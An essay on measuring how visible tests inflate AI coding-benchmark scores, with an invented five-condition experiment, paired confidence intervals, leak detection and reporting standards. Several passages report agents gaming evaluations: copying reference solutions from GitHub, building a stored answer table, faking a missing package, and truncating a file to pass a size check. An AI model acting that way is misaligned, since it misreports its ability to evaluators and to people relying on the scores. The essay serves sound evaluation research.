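Reading the tests is hard to separate from running them, because an agent with a command line can copy the test text into a file and run it. Removing the command line from conditions 1 to 4 would not solve this, because condition 5 would then add the command line as well as the tests. It seems better to leave the tools unchanged, search the logs for copied tests, and report how many runs in condition 4 used them.

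The order of the conditions also affects the results. A descriptive function name hints at what the function does, so prose requirements may help a model less if it already has the names. A sixth condition, with the requirements but not the names, would show how much the two overlap.

### An invented example with 200 tasks

Suppose a system attempts 200 tasks once under each condition. The table compares each condition with the one before it. "Newly failed" tasks are those the system solved with less information but failed with more.

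| Condition | Solved | Newly solved | Newly failed | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Description only | 80 (40%) | | | | |
| 2. Interface names | 98 (49%) | 25 | 7 | +9 | 3.6 to 14.4 |
| 3. Prose requirements | 112 (56%) | 24 | 10 | +7 | 1.4 to 12.6 |
| 4. Readable tests | 118 (59%) | 17 | 11 | +3 | −2.2 to 8.2 |
| 5. Runnable tests | 136 (68%) | 26 | 8 | +9 | 3.4 to 14.6 |

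The hint gain for runnable tests is 68% minus 40%, or 28 points. Its confidence interval depends on how many tasks changed outcome. Suppose that between conditions 1 and 5 the system newly solved 64 tasks and newly failed 8. With *b* tasks gained and *c* lost out of *n*, the standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, which here is √(72 − 56²/200)/200, or about 3.75 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, from 20.6 to 35.4 points. An evaluator who treated the two runs as independent would get a wider interval, from 18.6 to 37.4 points.

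Dan and colleagues compared scaffolds and reported paired counts. Of 642 tasks, the open-weight model Inkling solved 64 only with mini-swe-agent and 27 only with a scaffold called Pi. The difference is 5.8 percentage points, with an interval from 2.9 to 8.6.

In the invented example, being able to read the tests may have added nothing, because the interval for that step includes zero. If the same pattern held on a larger benchmark, the interval for a three-point gain would barely exclude zero with about 600 tasks.

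The newly failed tasks suggest that results vary from run to run. In Dan and colleagues' scaffold comparison, the task explained 32% of the variation, the model under 3% and the scaffold less than 1%. Almost all the rest was variation between runs on the same task. Several attempts per task would therefore help. The evaluator would average each task's attempts with and without hints, subtract the unhinted average from the hinted one, and calculate the standard error from the spread of those 200 differences. To compare two systems, the evaluator would subtract one system's gain on each task from the other's and apply the same method.

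Three attempts at 200 tasks in five conditions is 3,000 runs. Dan and colleagues spent between $2.30 and $3 per task on the leading models for which they give costs, so the experiment would cost roughly $7,000 to $9,000 per system. The tasks must also be hard enough for a hint to raise the score. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so a hint could add at most 0.6 points.

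The visible tests are still useful as a second measure. Suppose the answers from condition 1 pass them on 42% of tasks and the answers from condition 5 on 77%. The hint gain would then be 35 points, seven more than on the held-out tests. Someone should read the answers that account for the seven-point difference. Some may contain special cases for the visible tests, but others may be genuine but incomplete solutions, as many were in SpecBench.

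### Finding tests that the model was not meant to see

The measured gain from a hint understates its effect if the "unhinted" model has already found the tests. The simplest cause is that the evaluator left them in the task's files, but feedback can also reveal them. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes 60 training environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model. One listed the hidden tests by name after every failed submission. Those names alone can reveal design details, as in the Django task. The developers now return only correctness, scores and counts.

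In *SpecAgent*, Ma, Koul and colleagues (2025) studied code completion, in which a model writes the body of one missing function. They used REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 such problems from 11 open-source projects. Benchmarks of this kind delete the function but often leave the code that calls it, including tests. If the model has a search tool, a search for related code can then give it a hint by retrieving the tests that will grade its answer.

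To see what difference this made, they had an agent rebuild each project as it might have looked before anyone wrote the function. Deleting the calls to the function was not enough, because imports, comments and nearby code still revealed it. With their own search system, Qwen3-8B solved 30.9% of the problems on the ordinary projects and 27.9% on the rebuilt ones. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 34.3% to 28.0%, so its lead over the smaller model shrank from 3.4 points to 0.1.

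These differences are only a rough measure of the leak. The cleaned projects are artificial, and the agent may have removed some legitimate help from them. In the ordinary runs, the search took place later, when the developer was already asking for the function, so the system may have known better what to look for. The leaked code included ordinary callers as well as tests, so how much the tests alone contributed is unknown.

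An evaluator can check for leaks before any run by searching the task's files, including the project's stored history, for distinctive text from the grading tests and the reference solution. The evaluator can also put a meaningless marker string in their own copy of the tests. If the marker turns up in an agent's logs, the agent has seen that copy. The agent could still find an unmarked copy elsewhere, such as on the project's public website, so the evaluator also needs a record of every file the agent opened and every page it fetched.

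*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such checks on published scores. The developers found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks they used allowed some form of cheating, through the projects' history or a web search. They removed the leaked history, ran the models on the corrected versions, and had a model judge check every run for cheating. People also reviewed the results, and the developers reported no significant cheating. Model judges can miss cases, as those in ImpossibleBench did, so a clean result from one is weaker evidence than a run in which the model could not access the answers.

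An evaluator can block the leak and rerun the tasks to measure its effect directly, as Cursor did for its own model and others. While preparing their new version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks.

A separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocks code-hosting sites, hides leftover test files and revises 102 tasks. According to Dan and colleagues, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. If the model attempted all 731 public tasks, the net loss of 171 would be about 23 percentage points. The small number of new passes suggests that chance explains only a small part of this loss. Most of it probably came from losing access to finished solutions, so the drop is a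 poor measure of how much seeing the tests alone helps.

When evaluators close one leak, agents can turn to another, as the developers of Avalon-M1 found, so evaluators need to repeat the checks after every fix. Dan and colleagues now let the agent's environment connect only to the model. They also grade each submitted change in a fresh copy of the project, because some agents that could not download a software package had made a fake one outside their submission.

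### Benchmarks that limit the effect

Some benchmarks deliberately show the model some tests and hide others. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped develop, an agent has to rebuild one of 25 command-line programs without its source code. It gets the documentation, example tests, and a tool that checks its code against the visible tests. It can also run the original program on any input to see the correct output, so it has little to guess. This setup resembles condition 5.

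Epoch AI holds out 34% of the tests on average, so a stored table of answers like the one Codex built for SpecBench's C compiler would fail. The original program is absent during grading, so an agent can't pass by submitting a wrapper around it. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded.

MirrorCode is expensive, however. One run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The pass mark is also strict. The best versions of gotree, a bioinformatics program, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and technically failed. Models have probably seen the original source code in training, and Epoch AI can't rule out that this helps them. MirrorCode also requires a working program to copy, which nobody has when a user reports a bug or asks for something new.

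DeepSWE avoids old solutions by using new tasks. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks cover 91 active projects, and the people who wrote the tasks never submitted the solutions to those projects. Hand-written tests check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. The benchmark comes from Datacurve, which sells coding data to AI developers.

Datacurve compared DeepSWE's grading with SWE-Bench Pro's on 30 random tasks from each. It ran ten model configurations three times per task and had a language model judge whether each answer solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong answers 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

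Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion about DeepSWE in *TESTJACK*. They examined 2,848 answers that had passed its tests and found that 43.5% broke a requirement of the task. In one task, a compressed file had to be smaller than an earlier one, and the test compared only the sizes. An agent passed by cutting the end off a valid file, which made it impossible to decompress.

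In TestJack, one agent compares an answer with the task description and writes new tests for anything that looks wrong. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the answer fails it. A second agent then rejects tests that check for something the description does not ask for. The first agent can read the reference solution, so its tests are not blind, but the second agent avoids using that solution to decide what the task requires.

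The two estimates for DeepSWE differ so much partly because Datacurve asked whether an answer solved the problem, while Yao and colleagues searched each answer for any broken requirement, including implied ones. Datacurve has a commercial interest in a low error rate, and a judge not looking for a specific fault can easily overlook one. But TestJack may be too strict. A reduced version, which reuses tests found on one answer to check others, rejected 1,822 of the same answers, and the full version agreed with only half of those rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. DeepSWE's real rate of wrongly accepted answers is probably well above 0.3%, but the 43.5% estimate depends on reading the tasks strictly.

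The full method is also fairly expensive, at roughly $26,000, or $9 per answer. This estimate is based on the cheaper version, which cost $4,037 on three benchmarks and saved about 85%. TestJack also examines only answers that passed, so it can lower a score but can't correct a false failure. In a five-condition experiment, the evaluator would have to run every new test on the answers from all five conditions. Otherwise, the condition with the most passing answers would face the most new tests.

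METR estimates that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses whether a maintainer would merge a change as its standard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 of the benchmark runs held-out tests and also grades each change against a checklist that maintainers wrote. Cognition, which makes the benchmark, released version 2.0 in October 2026 with the same aim.

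This kind of grading could catch a special case written only to pass one visible test, which a maintainer would probably reject. Grading the answers from all five conditions this way could also show whether seeing the tests leads to worse code. But experts must write a checklist for every task, and they often disagree about what is good enough, as the maintainers in METR's study did. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a stake in what the benchmark rewards.

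One of Gabor's readers suggested having a second model play the manager. It would supply missing details only on request, and the log would record which details each run received. However, two runs of the same task could receive different help, which would make paired comparisons noisier. The evaluator could reduce this problem by writing the answers in advance and letting the second model only choose among them. The score would still depend partly on how well the second model recognizes a question, so the evaluator should use the same second model for every system.

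### What to publish with the score

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of any audit, the unstated interface details that the tests require, the steps taken against leaks, the remaining uncertainty, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around it, without learning that some tasks were faulty or that models may have memorized them.

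For visible tests, a published score needs a few more details:

- which tests the model could see, and whether the same tests graded the answer
- whether it could run them, how often, and what output it received
- which names, messages and requirements in the prompt came from the tests
- the score in each condition on the same tasks, with the numbers of tasks gained and lost
- which tasks the evaluator left out, and why
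- how the evaluator looked for unplanned exposure, and what turned up

The list of omitted tasks matters because omitting tasks from only the hinted score can inflate the hint gain. Han and colleagues apparently omitted tasks this way with TDFlow.

For the invented system, a short report might read: "Graded on held-out tests, the model solved 40% of tasks with the description only and 68% when it could read and run the visible tests. The gain was 28 points (95% interval 20.6 to 35.4), with 64 tasks gained and 8 lost. The model had one attempt per task in each condition." A table of the other conditions could follow.

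Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks. In announcing GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the model scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the tasks or how they were checked. A company could keep its tasks secret and still state what the model saw and publish the score in each condition.

When the tasks are public, the most useful addition to a report is a file with the result for every task. Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for publishing audit findings without saying which tasks failed the audits, which prevents others from recalculating scores without those tasks. Dan and colleagues say they release the grade for every task in every run. With such a file, anyone can count the tasks gained and lost between two conditions.
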